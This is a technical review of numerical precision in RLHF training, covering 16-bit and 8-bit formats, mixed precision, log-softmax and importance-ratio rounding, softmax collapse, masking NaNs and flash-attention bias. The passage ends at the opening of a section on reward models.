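# Numerical stability of reinforcement learning from human feedback in reduced-precision training

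## What RLHF computes and how 16-bit numbers store it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Most of the arithmetic uses number formats of 16 bits or fewer, which need at most half the memory of the ordinary 32-bit format and which graphics processors multiply several times faster. But a 16-bit number holds only two or three significant decimal digits, which is enough for most of deep learning. When it is not enough, a run may fail visibly, with a loss that jumps or becomes NaN ("not a number"), or it may continue without an error message, using a slightly wrong reward, probability or weight update.

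### One step of an RLHF run

The language model in training is the policy, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. At each position in a response it produces a raw score, the logit z(v), for every token v in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training works with the logarithms of these probabilities. For the token y_t at position t, given the prompt and the tokens before it,

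log π_θ(y_t) = z(y_t) − log Σ_v exp(z(v)).

The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens.

A step begins with the sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM that holds a copy of the policy's weights and generates a batch of responses token by token. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) uses μ for the distribution the sampler draws from. μ should equal π_θ when both use the same weights, but the two differ slightly because the sampler and the training program do the same calculation in different ways and round differently.

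The reward model then gives each response a score R. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the internal representation of the last token into a single number. The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the loss −log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected). The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that people prefer the chosen response. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged in exact arithmetic.

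RLHF computes advantages from the scores. An advantage A measures how much better a response did than some baseline. The update makes the response's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Next the trainer, a separate program from the sampler, feeds the finished responses back through the network, all positions at once, and computes log π_θ(y_t) for itself. It usually does the same with a frozen reference model π_ref, often the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. These log-probabilities enter the loss in two places. One is the importance ratio,

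r_t = π_θ(y_t) / π_old(y_t) = exp(log π_θ(y_t) − log π_old(y_t)),

which compares the policy under revision with π_old, the policy that produced the batch. The other is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. It charges the policy, at a rate β, for moving away from π_ref.

The trainer combines all this into a loss and computes its gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. The sampler then receives a copy of the new weights, usually in a 16-bit format, and uses them to generate the next batch of responses.

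Two algorithms account for most of the work on this subject. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which maximises for each token

min(r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t),

where clip holds the ratio inside the interval and ε is commonly 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio already exceeds 1.2, the clipped term is a constant, its gradient is zero, and the token adds nothing more to the update. With a negative advantage the same happens below 0.8. The rule lets the trainer reuse one batch for several updates without moving the policy too far, and a good deal depends on it: on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. PPO takes its baseline from a value network, a further model that predicts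 the reward to come and that, in language-model training, is typically about as large as the policy.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value network. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The sampler writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G).

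GRPO gives every token in response i the same advantage A_i. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but adds the KL penalty to the loss, whereas the usual PPO recipe for language models subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward at each token. The original GRPO averages the loss within each response, then across responses. *PrAg-PO* (2026) instead averages over all the tokens in a group, which is now common in training libraries such as TRL and verl.

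The DeepSeek run used a learned reward model, 64 responses per question, β = 0.04 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It made a single update after each round of sampling, so π_θ and π_old had identical weights when the trainer computed its ratios, and every r_t would have been 1 in exact arithmetic. In a run like this, any other value comes from rounding or from a difference between the programs that computed the two probabilities.

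### How a 16-bit format holds a number

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some fraction bits. In BF16, sign s, exponent field E and fraction f represent the value (−1)^s × 1.f × 2^(E − 127). The exponent bits determine the range, and the fraction bits determine how many numbers lie between one power of two and the next, which is 128 in BF16 and 1,024 in FP16. The spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. Reward scores of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore remain distinct in BF16, but adding 100 to both makes them round to the same number.

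The table compares the relevant formats. The FP32 row uses the bit counts and exponent limits in *Unit Scaling* (2023), and the 16-bit rows follow Qi and colleagues. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed the two 8-bit formats in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*. The names of the 8-bit formats give the number of exponent bits (E) and fraction, or mantissa, bits (M).

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Spacing just above 1 |
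|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 0.25 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.0156 | 0.125 |

When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearer one, or in a tie, to the one whose last fraction bit is zero. The error is at most half the gap between those two numbers, which is about 0.4 percent of the result in BF16 and 0.05 percent in FP16.

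A result beyond a format's largest value overflows, and in most formats it becomes infinity. Infinity minus infinity, or zero times infinity, gives NaN, and almost every later result that depends on a NaN is also NaN. FP16 can hold e¹¹ (about 59,900) but not e¹², so programs shift the logits downwards before softmax exponentiates them. E4M3 has no infinity because Micikevicius and colleagues gave nearly all the bit patterns usually reserved for special values to ordinary numbers, which raised the largest value from 240 to 448. Software for E4M3 generally replaces values that are too large with 448, and without that replacement they become NaN.

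Underflow happens at the small end of a format's range. Below the smallest normal value, a format may have subnormal numbers, which lose significant digits as they get smaller, and below those there is only zero. The smallest positive number in FP16 is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero in FP16, but BF16 can store it.

Absorption, the loss of a small number when it is added to a much larger one, can happen with ordinary values. For example, 1.0 + 0.001 gives 1.0 in BF16. The hardware first lines up the exponents, which moves the digits of 0.001 ten binary places to the right, but BF16 keeps only seven places for a result between 1 and 2. The exact sum, 1.001, lies between the neighbouring BF16 values 1.0 and 1.0078, and it rounds down because it is below their midpoint, 1.0039. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) shows the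 same result from a three-line PyTorch program. FP16 returns 1.00098 for the same sum.

Rounding away a thousandth once seldom matters, but training repeatedly adds small numbers to large ones. Adding 0.001 to 1.0 a thousand times should give 2. With rounding after each addition, the result is about 1.98 in FP16 and still 1.0 in BF16, and neither calculation raises an error.

### Mixed precision

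Trainers avoid most of these losses by combining 16-bit and 32-bit formats. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) established this approach. It stored weights, activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and gradients in FP16. Matrix multiplications took FP16 inputs but added up the products in FP32, and long sums, such as the one inside softmax, also ran in FP32. The optimizer updated a separate FP32 copy of the weights, called the master weights, and each iteration made a new FP16 copy from it. The optimizer's running averages normally stay in FP32 too, as *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes.

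Master weights are kept in FP32 to avoid underflow and absorption. An update is a gradient multiplied by a small learning rate, and the product may be too small for FP16 to represent. In a Mandarin speech model, Narang and colleagues found that about 5 percent of weight gradients were below 2⁻²⁴ even before multiplication by the learning rate. An update large enough for FP16 can still be lost when the optimizer adds it to the weight, which can happen once the weight is about 2,048 times larger than the update. Updating the FP16 weights directly reduced the speech model's accuracy by 80 percent in relative terms, while using FP32 master weights matched the accuracy of full FP32 training.

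BF16 removes most of the underflow but makes absorption worse, because the critical ratio drops from about 2,048 to about 256. Zamirai and colleagues trained a BERT language model entirely in BF16, and its accuracy was 16 percent lower in training and 7 percent lower in validation than with 32-bit training. When they kept the weights in 32 bits and every other value in 16, their models matched the 32-bit baseline, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from rounding the weight updates.

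Both teams measured this in supervised training, but the problem is worse at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, for example 10⁻⁶. In BF16, even a weight as small as 0.01 needs an update of 0.00003, thirty times as much, before its stored value changes. Hugging Face saw this effect in GRPO with a rule-computed reward. A 0.6-billion-parameter model with BF16 weights and no FP32 copy failed to learn at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but learned at 10⁻⁵. The same model learned at 10⁻⁶ with FP32 weights and BF16 arithmetic.

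Programmers rarely choose the format of each operation by hand. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* (2025) describes autocast, which picks a format for each kind of operation as the network runs. The model's weights stay in FP32. On graphics processors, autocast converts the inputs of matrix multiplications and linear layers to the 16-bit format, and these operations return 16-bit outputs. It converts the inputs of softmax, log-softmax, exponentials, logarithms, sums and the common loss functions to FP32. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, each operation uses the format that autocast chose for it in the forward pass.

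Under these lists, autocast can run an operation in FP32 on inputs that have already lost precision. The logits and a reward model's score both come out of linear layers, so by default they are rounded to 16 bits. Log-softmax then converts the logits to FP32, but the conversion cannot restore the lost digits. Subtraction is on none of the lists and runs in the format of its inputs. A program that saves its log-probabilities in BF16 therefore subtracts them in BF16, even though the exponential that follows runs in FP32.

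### From FP16 to BF16

The 2017 recipe used FP16, which has a narrow range, so it needed loss scaling: multiplying the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not underflow. BF16 began as a storage format inside Google's training systems, where it reduced traffic between machines. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, then trained image, speech, translation and recommendation models with emulated BF16 and reported results comparable to FP32, without loss scaling or changes to any setting. They kept an FP32 copy of the weights for the updates.

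Convenience was another major reason BF16 spread. Qi and colleagues point out that loss scaling on many machines requires all of them to check for overflow together before each optimizer step, and BF16 made that check unnecessary. The format became the default for large language models once Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's processors, starting with the Ampere generation, supported it.

The same researchers now propose returning to FP16 for reinforcement learning because they value its finer spacing more than the range it gives up. They argue, in part, that pretraining has already settled the size of a model's weights and activations, so BF16's extreme range is no longer needed. But PyTorch's documentation warns that most models pretrained in BF16 cannot operate within FP16's limit of 65,504 and that their gradients will overflow. The documentation gives no figures to support this warning, and Qi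 and colleagues did train several model families in FP16. Whether FP16 works probably depends on the model, so it makes sense to watch for overflow after switching.

### Why reinforcement learning is more exposed

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formats, usually without trouble. In an appendix to its report, Hugging Face compares it with RLHF by tracing how a single error affects each loss. Suppose rounding shifts the log-probability of token t by a small amount δ_t.

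Supervised training minimises the average of −log π_θ(y_t). The errors δ_t are additive, so they shift the loss by their mean and leave some noise in the gradient. Much of this noise averages out over the tokens of a batch because rounding errors fall in both directions. The errors do not change the weight of any token relative to the others.

PPO and GRPO subtract the old log-probability of each token from the new one, then exponentiate the difference to get the ratio r_t. The difference is much smaller than the log-probabilities, but their errors do not shrink with it. For example, if a token's log-probability is near −5 and is stored in BF16, the spacing between representable values is 0.031, which is small relative to 5. But if an update changes the log-probability by only 0.001, the stored difference must still be a multiple of 0.031, so the ratio is either exactly 1 or differs from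 1 by at least 3%. The exponential turns an error of δ_t in the difference into a factor of exp(δ_t) in r_t. Some algorithms use one ratio for the whole response, so the token errors add up before the exponential. An error of +0.001 on each of 1,000 tokens multiplies that ratio by 2.7.

Clipping adds a threshold that has no counterpart in supervised training. With ε = 0.2, an error of 0.19 in the log-ratio is enough to push a ratio from 1 past 1.2, since ln 1.2 = 0.182. A token with a positive advantage then drops out of the update even though the policy's probability for it has not changed.

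Supervised training also differs in using fixed examples, so a poor update does not change the next batch. In reinforcement learning, the sampler generates the next batch with the updated weights. If rounding has kept the policy from improving, the responses are no better than before, the same errors recur on the same tokens, and the run can stall permanently.

Hugging Face's account of the losses is a derivation that holds for any model, but its measurements of how much the errors matter in practice come from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a task that rewarded it for stopping early. The measurements show that a precision gap between sampler and trainer can stop a run completely, but not how often this happens in larger runs.

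### Where the rewards come from

In the stopping-early example, no person judged the responses. Hugging Face used one line of code to compute the reward as minus the number of tokens. Recent experiments also mostly use automatic rewards, in which a program checks the response against a rule. The standard case is a mathematics problem with a known answer. The mathematics stage in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correct answers, and it drops any group of responses that are all right or all wrong because the advantages in such a group are all zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a verifier that returns 1 or 0, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also uses a rule-based verifier.

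The policy computes log-probabilities in the same way whether a rule or a model supplied the reward R. The same is true of the ratios, the weight updates and the copy of the weights that goes to the sampler. A rounding error found in any of these steps with rule-checked rewards is therefore good evidence about RLHF, although its consequences may differ from task to task.

Every format in the table stores rewards of zero and one exactly, but a learned score can be any number. If the reward model outputs its scores in BF16, scores between 4 and 8 that are less than 0.016 apart will often come out equal. An advantage computed from 16-bit scores therefore depends on precision. Hugging Face treats the advantage as the one factor in the GRPO gradient that does not, which is correct when the reward is a token count.

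*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* and *Reasoning Curriculum* both omit the KL penalty, the latter to encourage exploration, so their runs can't show how rounding distorts it.

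## Computing softmax and log-probabilities safely

The importance ratio and the KL penalty both depend on a token's log-probability, which is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits in the vocabulary. Even ordinary logits can have exponentials outside a 16-bit format's range. A standard rearrangement of the formula prevents overflow but not rounding error, and most of the failures in this section can occur in code that uses it correctly.

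### Overflow and the shift by the maximum

The textbook formula for softmax is

π(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ_w exp(z(w)).

In FP16, exp(z) overflows once z exceeds about 11.09, the natural logarithm of 65,504. BF16 and FP32 have almost the same largest value, so the limit is about 88.7 in both. exp(z) rounds to zero when z is below about −17.3 in FP16 and below about −104 in FP32.

*DeepStability* (2022), a study of unstable numerical methods in deep learning, works through both failures. For the logits 10, 100 and 1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, the exponentials are 22,026.5, infinity and infinity, so their sum is infinite. The first probability is therefore 0, and the other two are infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. For −1,000, −10,000 and −1,000,000, every exponential is zero, so every probability is zero divided by zero, which is also NaN. FP16 overflows on much less extreme logits. Blanchard,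 Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, took 2,500 sets of logits, with values from about −19 to 20, from a small network that classified handwritten digits. In simulated FP16, the unshifted sum overflowed on 475 of the sets.

The remedy relies on the fact that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For any number a,

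log Σ_v exp(z(v)) = log(e^a Σ_v exp(z(v) − a)) = a + log Σ_v exp(z(v) − a).

If a is the largest logit, every exponent is zero or negative and nothing overflows. The largest term is exactly 1, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm can't be minus infinity. Substituting this into the definition of the log-probability gives the log-softmax form:

log π(y) = (z(y) − a) − log Σ_v exp(z(v) − a).

A program should use this form directly instead of computing the probabilities and then taking their logarithms. For the logits 10, 100 and 1,000, a shifted softmax returns the probabilities 0, 0 and 1, and the logarithms of the first two are minus infinity. Log-softmax returns −990, −900 and 0. An RLHF trainer later subtracts log-probabilities, and subtracting minus infinity from itself gives NaN.

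### How accurate the different forms are

The shift adds a subtraction, which can add a rounding error, so Blanchard and colleagues derived error bounds for each way of computing softmax. In the table, n is the number of logits, L is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (0.0039 in BF16, 0.00049 in FP16 and 0.00000006 in FP32). Each bound applies to the largest error in any probability, divided by the largest probability, and omits terms of order u².

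| Form | Error bound |
|---|---|
| exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_i), without a shift | (n + 3)u |
| exp(z_j − a) / Σ exp(z_i − a), with a = z_max | (n + 2 + 2(z_max − z_min))u |
| exp(z_j − L), with L from the shifted sum | (1 + max_j \|z_j − L\| + \|L + n − z_min\|)u |

The error bound for the shifted form has an extra term for the range of the logits, but this makes little difference in practice. A logit far below the maximum acquires a larger relative error, but its exponential is tiny, so the error contributes almost nothing to the sum. The shifted and unshifted logarithms of the sum had identical errors on 1,863 of the 2,025 sets of digit logits that did not overflow.

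Some libraries use the last form in the table because it avoids a division, but in the same experiments it was usually less accurate than the shifted form with division. The exponential converts an absolute error in its input into a relative error in its output, and the absolute error grows with the size of the input. For example, a log-probability of −10 stored in BF16 can be off by 0.031, which changes the probability by 3 percent. Blanchard and colleagues recommend the shifted form with division, but an RLHF trainer can't always use it, because the trainer saves log-probabilities and later exponentiates their differences to form importance ratios.

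All three bounds grow with n and guarantee nothing once n reaches 1/u, which is 2,048 in FP16 and 256 in BF16. The small model in Hugging Face's experiments has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. These bounds are worst cases, and Blanchard and colleagues note that n can usually be replaced by a small multiple of its square root, since rounding errors partly cancel. But the square root of 151,936 is about 390, and multiplying that by u still gives about 1.5 in BF16, compared with 0.00002 in FP32. The sum over the vocabulary therefore needs FP32, which autocast uses for softmax.

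Underflow is harmless when the terms that become zero add up to very little relative to the rest of the sum. Without a shift, all the terms may underflow. With the shift, the largest term is always 1, and an FP32 term disappears only below about 10⁻⁴⁵. FP16 terms disappear at larger values. If 151,936 terms each fell just below the FP16 underflow limit, the sum would lose about 0.0045, roughly nine times the largest FP16 rounding error near 1. This case is artificial, but it shows that whether underflow is harmless depends on the vocabulary size as well as the shift.

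### Rounding that the shift leaves in place

The output layer usually produces logits in BF16, whose values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.00 and 20.06 both round to 20 before the shift, so softmax gives the two tokens equal probabilities when one should be 6 percent more likely than the other. FP16 values in this range are spaced 0.0156 apart, so rounding changes a logit by at most 0.0078.

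BF16 can also round probabilities near 1 to exactly 1. The largest BF16 number below 1 is 0.9961, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and its logarithm becomes 0 instead of −0.001. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to the chosen token's own logit is 1 − π(y), so it becomes 0 instead of 0.001. BF16 can store −0.001 accurately because its numbers are closely spaced near zero. Computing the log-probability in FP32 and then rounding it therefore preserves information that would be lost by rounding the probability first.

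Absorption can also distort the sum inside softmax. Suppose the most likely token contributes 1 to the shifted sum and a thousand alternatives contribute 0.003 each. The total should be 4, which gives the top token a probability of 0.25. But a BF16 running total stays at 1, so the computed probability is 1.

Near 1,000, BF16 values are 4 apart. If a program adds token log-probabilities of −1 one at a time in BF16, the total gets stuck at −256, no matter how many more tokens follow. This would corrupt the whole-response log-probabilities used in preference losses. For a 1,000-token response, adding in FP32 and rounding once at the end would give the correct total of −1,000.

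These examples all come from arithmetic, so they apply whether the reward is learned or checked by rules. How often each one occurs depends on where a program converts numbers from one format to another.

### Why rare tokens have the largest errors

Rounding disturbs every logit in the vocabulary, and the error in one token's log-probability depends on all of them. Hugging Face derives the relationship. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to z(v) is 1 − π(y) when v is the chosen token y, and −π(v) for any other token. If rounding changes each logit by a small amount δz(v), multiplying each change by its derivative and adding up gives, to first order,

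δ log π(y) ≈ δz(y) − Σ_v π(v) δz(v).

To first order, the error in the chosen token's log-probability is that token's logit error minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit errors. An equal error in every logit would cancel, but in practice the errors differ because the spacing of BF16 numbers depends on the size of each logit.

The chosen token is itself part of the average. Taking it out and writing p for its probability gives

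δ log π(y) ≈ (1 − p)(δz(y) − m),

where m is the weighted average error of the other tokens. The factor 1 − p explains the effect of rarity. Suppose the chosen logit is 0.05 too high and the others average 0.05 too low. At p = 0.99, the log-probability is off by only 0.001. At p = 0.5 the error is 0.05, and at p = 0.001 it is almost 0.1, which makes the token's computed probability about 10 percent too high.

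A rare token often has a small logit, which BF16 stores with less rounding error than a large one. Its log-probability still picks up the rounding errors in the common tokens' logits, because the calculation subtracts the log-sum-exp of all the logits. If one token holds nearly all the probability and its logit rounds up by 0.06, the log-probability of every other token falls by about 0.06, while that token's own log-probability barely changes.

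These errors can affect what a model learns. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on training a large reasoning model, found that words such as "However" and "Wait", where the model often began to check its reasoning, were typically rare and had low probabilities in the base model.

### Computing the output layer in FP32

One remedy is to run the output layer in FP32, so that logits near 20 are no longer rounded to multiples of 0.125. In *MiniMax-M1*, the sampler and the trainer gave noticeably different probabilities to the same tokens, and the reward failed to grow. A layer-by-layer comparison traced most of the difference to very large activations at the output layer. With that layer in FP32, the correlation between their probabilities rose from a little over 0.9 to more than 0.99, and the reward then increased. The full training run combined rule-checked tasks with tasks scored by reward models,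 so this evidence is closer to RLHF than most.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested the same change on a dense model with 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with rule-checked answers. They ran the output layer in FP32 in both the sampler and the trainer, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems as computation increased. The change raised the curve's plateau from 0.52 to 0.61. This is a large effect for a change to one layer, although both numbers are extrapolated limits, not scores the models reached.

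The two results do not fully agree. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the mismatch did not appear in smaller dense models with ordinary attention, yet Khatri and colleagues improved a model of that kind. One possible explanation is that a mismatch too small to stop the reward from growing can still lower the final pass rate. Khatri and colleagues also let the sampler lag up to eight updates behind the trainer, so their loss depended heavily on importance ratios.

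Qi and colleagues, however, write that an FP32 output layer is not enough to prevent training collapse. They base this on two earlier studies and did not measure it themselves. Their claim is compatible with the gains above, because an FP32 output layer could improve performance in stable runs without preventing collapse in unstable ones.

Computing the output layer in FP32 should be only a partial remedy, because the layers below have already rounded its input many times. FP32 prevents new rounding in the last multiplication but cannot undo those earlier errors. When Hugging Face compared a full FP32 pass with a BF16 pass through the same weights, the log-probabilities differed by about 0.076, which it attributed to errors that accumulate through all the layers.

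Computing logits in FP32 requires a moderate amount of extra memory. With a vocabulary of 151,936, the FP32 logits for a 16,384-token sequence take about 10 gigabytes, twice as much as in BF16, though a program can process the sequence in pieces to avoid storing them all at once. Both the sampler and the trainer should use FP32 logits, because if only one does, the two still round their logits differently.

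### Softmax collapse

In some cases even FP32 is too coarse for the sum inside softmax. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied small networks that learned tasks such as addition modulo 113. Such networks sometimes show "grokking", where they first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. After memorisation, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. Eventually the correct answer's logit is so much larger than the others that adding their terms to 1 still gives exactly 1. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse.

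Improvement on new examples stopped when the collapse began. The collapse came earlier in FP32 than in FP64, and earlier still in FP16. Manually setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped learning in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradient was the cause.

Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the point at which this happens. Let m now stand for the margin, the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others. The sum is then 1 + e^(−m), and the correct answer's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In a format with b significant bits, counting the leading 1, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^(1 − b). Anything smaller than half that gap disappears, so the collapse occurs when e^(−m) < 2^(−b), or

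m > b ln 2.

The threshold is 5.5 in BF16, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.996, and 16.6 in FP32, which corresponds to a probability within 0.00000006 of 1. Language models often assign the next token a probability above 0.996, so a softmax computed entirely in BF16 would collapse often. In FP32 it would collapse only when the model is far more confident.

The collapse can also make training unstable. The logit gradients should sum to zero, but after a collapse the correct answer's gradient is zero while the others remain slightly positive. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Grokking or Glitching?* that this imbalance makes the average of the output weights drift, which changes the features that feed the output layer and strengthens the drift. Meanwhile, Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, and that average keeps shrinking. When a few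 examples drop back below the threshold, their gradients return and the next update is typically about 50 times the size of the one before, which makes the loss spike. Computing only the logits and the loss in 64 bits removed these spikes, even with the weights still in FP32.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) avoids the need for 64 bits by rewriting the formula. The standard code computes the correct answer's gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which rounds to 1 − 1 = 0 when m is large. The algebraically equal expression −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) keeps the small number in the numerator, so the result stays nonzero until e^(−m) itself underflows. For the loss, the paper uses the library function log1p, which computes log(1 + x) accurately for very small x. Blanchard and colleagues had already recommended log1p for the log-sum-exp. They correctly considered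 1 + x safe for computing the probabilities, but the gradient depends on a probability's distance from 1, which is lost when 1 + x rounds to 1.

In one modular-arithmetic task without weight decay, a loss spike at the FP32 threshold cut test accuracy with the standard code from 61 to 23 percent, while the rewritten version reached 85 percent. Prieto and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, StableMax, which replaces the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. It let their networks learn without weight decay, but it also changes the probabilities. When Barron and colleagues tried it, margins grew into the thousands and accuracy was lower than with their own version.

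None of these studies involved RLHF, and Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. An RLHF batch probably offers some further protection, because it nearly always contains uncertain tokens whose gradients keep Adam's running averages from shrinking towards zero. Very confident stretches do still occur, however. In *MiniMax-M1*, the sampler stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, since these were usually endless repetitions.

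Barron and colleagues describe a related error that arises when a program subtracts two nearly identical distributions. They gave a small student network the same weights as its teacher, so the gradient between the two should have been exactly zero. In BF16 it was about 0.001 because the program computed the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways. Adam amplified this error until the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy. An RLHF policy often starts out identical to its reference model, so a penalty computed over the full vocabulary could have the same problem.

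### How masks and entropy produce NaN

Programs exclude a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. Attention does this to hide later tokens, and samplers do it to remove unlikely ones. The method works as long as the row contains at least one finite score. If every entry is masked, as can happen at a padding position, the maximum is also minus infinity, and subtracting it from each score produces NaN. A safe implementation finds such rows, replaces their scores with zeros, and sets their output to zero after the softmax.

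Another common solution is to replace minus infinity with a large negative number. Every entry in a fully masked row then gets the same probability, which is finite but meaningless, so the program must ignore it. The number also has to fit the format. In FP16, −1,000,000,000 overflows to minus infinity and brings the original problem back. The most negative FP16 number, −65,504, is safe if the program overwrites the score with it, but adding it to a score of −20 overflows.

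Entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, is another source of NaN. Its formula is −Σ_v π(v) log π(v), so an excluded token contributes zero times minus infinity, which evaluates to NaN. The correct contribution is zero, because p log p approaches zero as p does, so the safe form replaces the excluded tokens' log-probabilities with 0 before multiplying. Underflow alone causes no NaN if the log-probabilities come from log-softmax, because a token with a computed probability of 0 can still have a finite log-probability, such as −990, and their product is 0. The alternative formula log Σ_v exp(z(v)) − Σ_v π(v) z(v) needs the same precaution, because an excluded token's logit is still minus infinity.

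Trainers also mask the loss to leave out prompt and padding tokens. If they do this by multiplying each token's loss by 1 or 0, an importance ratio that has overflowed at a padding position makes the average over the whole batch NaN, because zero times infinity is NaN. The program should instead select values, for instance with PyTorch's `where` function, which returns 0 at masked positions whatever the loss there.

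Selection after the fact protects the loss but not always the gradient. In the backward pass, `where` sends a gradient of zero to the discarded value, and the chain rule multiplies that zero by the derivative of whatever produced the value. If the derivative is infinite, the result is NaN again. The full remedy selects twice:

loss = where(keep, f(where(keep, x, c)), 0),

where c is any constant at which the function f and its derivative are finite. The inner selection ensures that f never receives the bad input.

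An early published version of Barron and colleagues' code, written to fix a rare rounding error, applied log-sum-exp to all the logits except the largest. The first token in causal attention can attend only to itself, so every other score in its row is minus infinity, and the code took the logarithm of zero. The probabilities were correct, but the gradients were NaN. Maaz found the problem with an automatic test that generated up to 10,000 random inputs and checked that softmax's gradients added up to zero. The standard PyTorch softmax did not produce NaN on his example. Maaz's version applies log1p, which has a finite derivative at zero, directly to the sum of exponentials, and Barron and colleagues have since corrected their code.

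### How flash attention made the loss explode

Attention layers also use softmax to set how much each token draws on the others. Flash attention, a widely used algorithm, computes attention in blocks to avoid storing a score for every pair of tokens. It subtracts the largest score in each row, exponentiates, multiplies the resulting weights by vectors called values, and normalises the total at the end.

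For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 models trained in BF16 with flash attention ran normally for thousands of steps before the loss exploded. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure and changed one part of the calculation at a time. Using standard attention in only the second layer helped, as did computing the product of attention weights and values in FP32. Turning off flash attention's division into blocks did not help.

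The problem began with the shift by the maximum, which gives the largest score in a row a weight of exp(0), exactly 1. If several scores tie for the maximum, each of their values enters the sum at full size. In the affected features, most of these values were negative. Adding two negative BF16 numbers of similar size often produces one bit more than the format can hold, so the result has to be rounded. Smaller terms already in the sum tended to push the rounding towards the more negative result. In one addition, −4.704 was rounded to −4.719.

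A single error of this size would be harmless, but the errors in the attention output were mostly negative. The backward pass multiplies this output by the gradient from later layers, which was also mostly negative in the same features, so the errors in the product were mostly positive. These errors pushed the weights in similar directions across tokens and training steps, and they built up until the weights and activations became abnormally large and the loss exploded.

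Qiu and Yao fixed this by changing the shift. When the maximum occurs more than once, they subtract a multiple of it if it is positive, and zero if it is negative. This keeps every weight below 1 and leaves the exact result unchanged, because softmax doesn't depend on the shift. They set the multiple between 2 and 8, since a smaller one could let the weights round back to 1 and a larger one could cause underflow. With a multiple of 2, a small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps and a medium-sized one for 100,000 without an explosion.

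Qiu and Yao did not study RLHF either, and they caution that their explanation may not extend to other architectures or larger models. RLHF trainers often use flash attention in BF16, so the same bias could arise there. It would probably build up much more slowly, because the GPT-2 runs reached a learning rate of 10⁻³, a thousand times the 10⁻⁶ typical of reinforcement learning.

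## Training and scoring with a reward model in low precision

The layers of a reward model usually run in BF16, so its scores contain rounding errors that carry into both reward model training and RLHF. During reward model training, the loss depends on the difference between two scores, and the main danger is overflow. During RLHF, the trainer compares and rescales the scores of several responses to the same prompt, and an error of a few hundredths can change which response scores highest. Few researchers have measured how number formats affect reward models, so this section relies largely on arithmetic and on measurements from classifiers and search systems that compute scores in a similar way.

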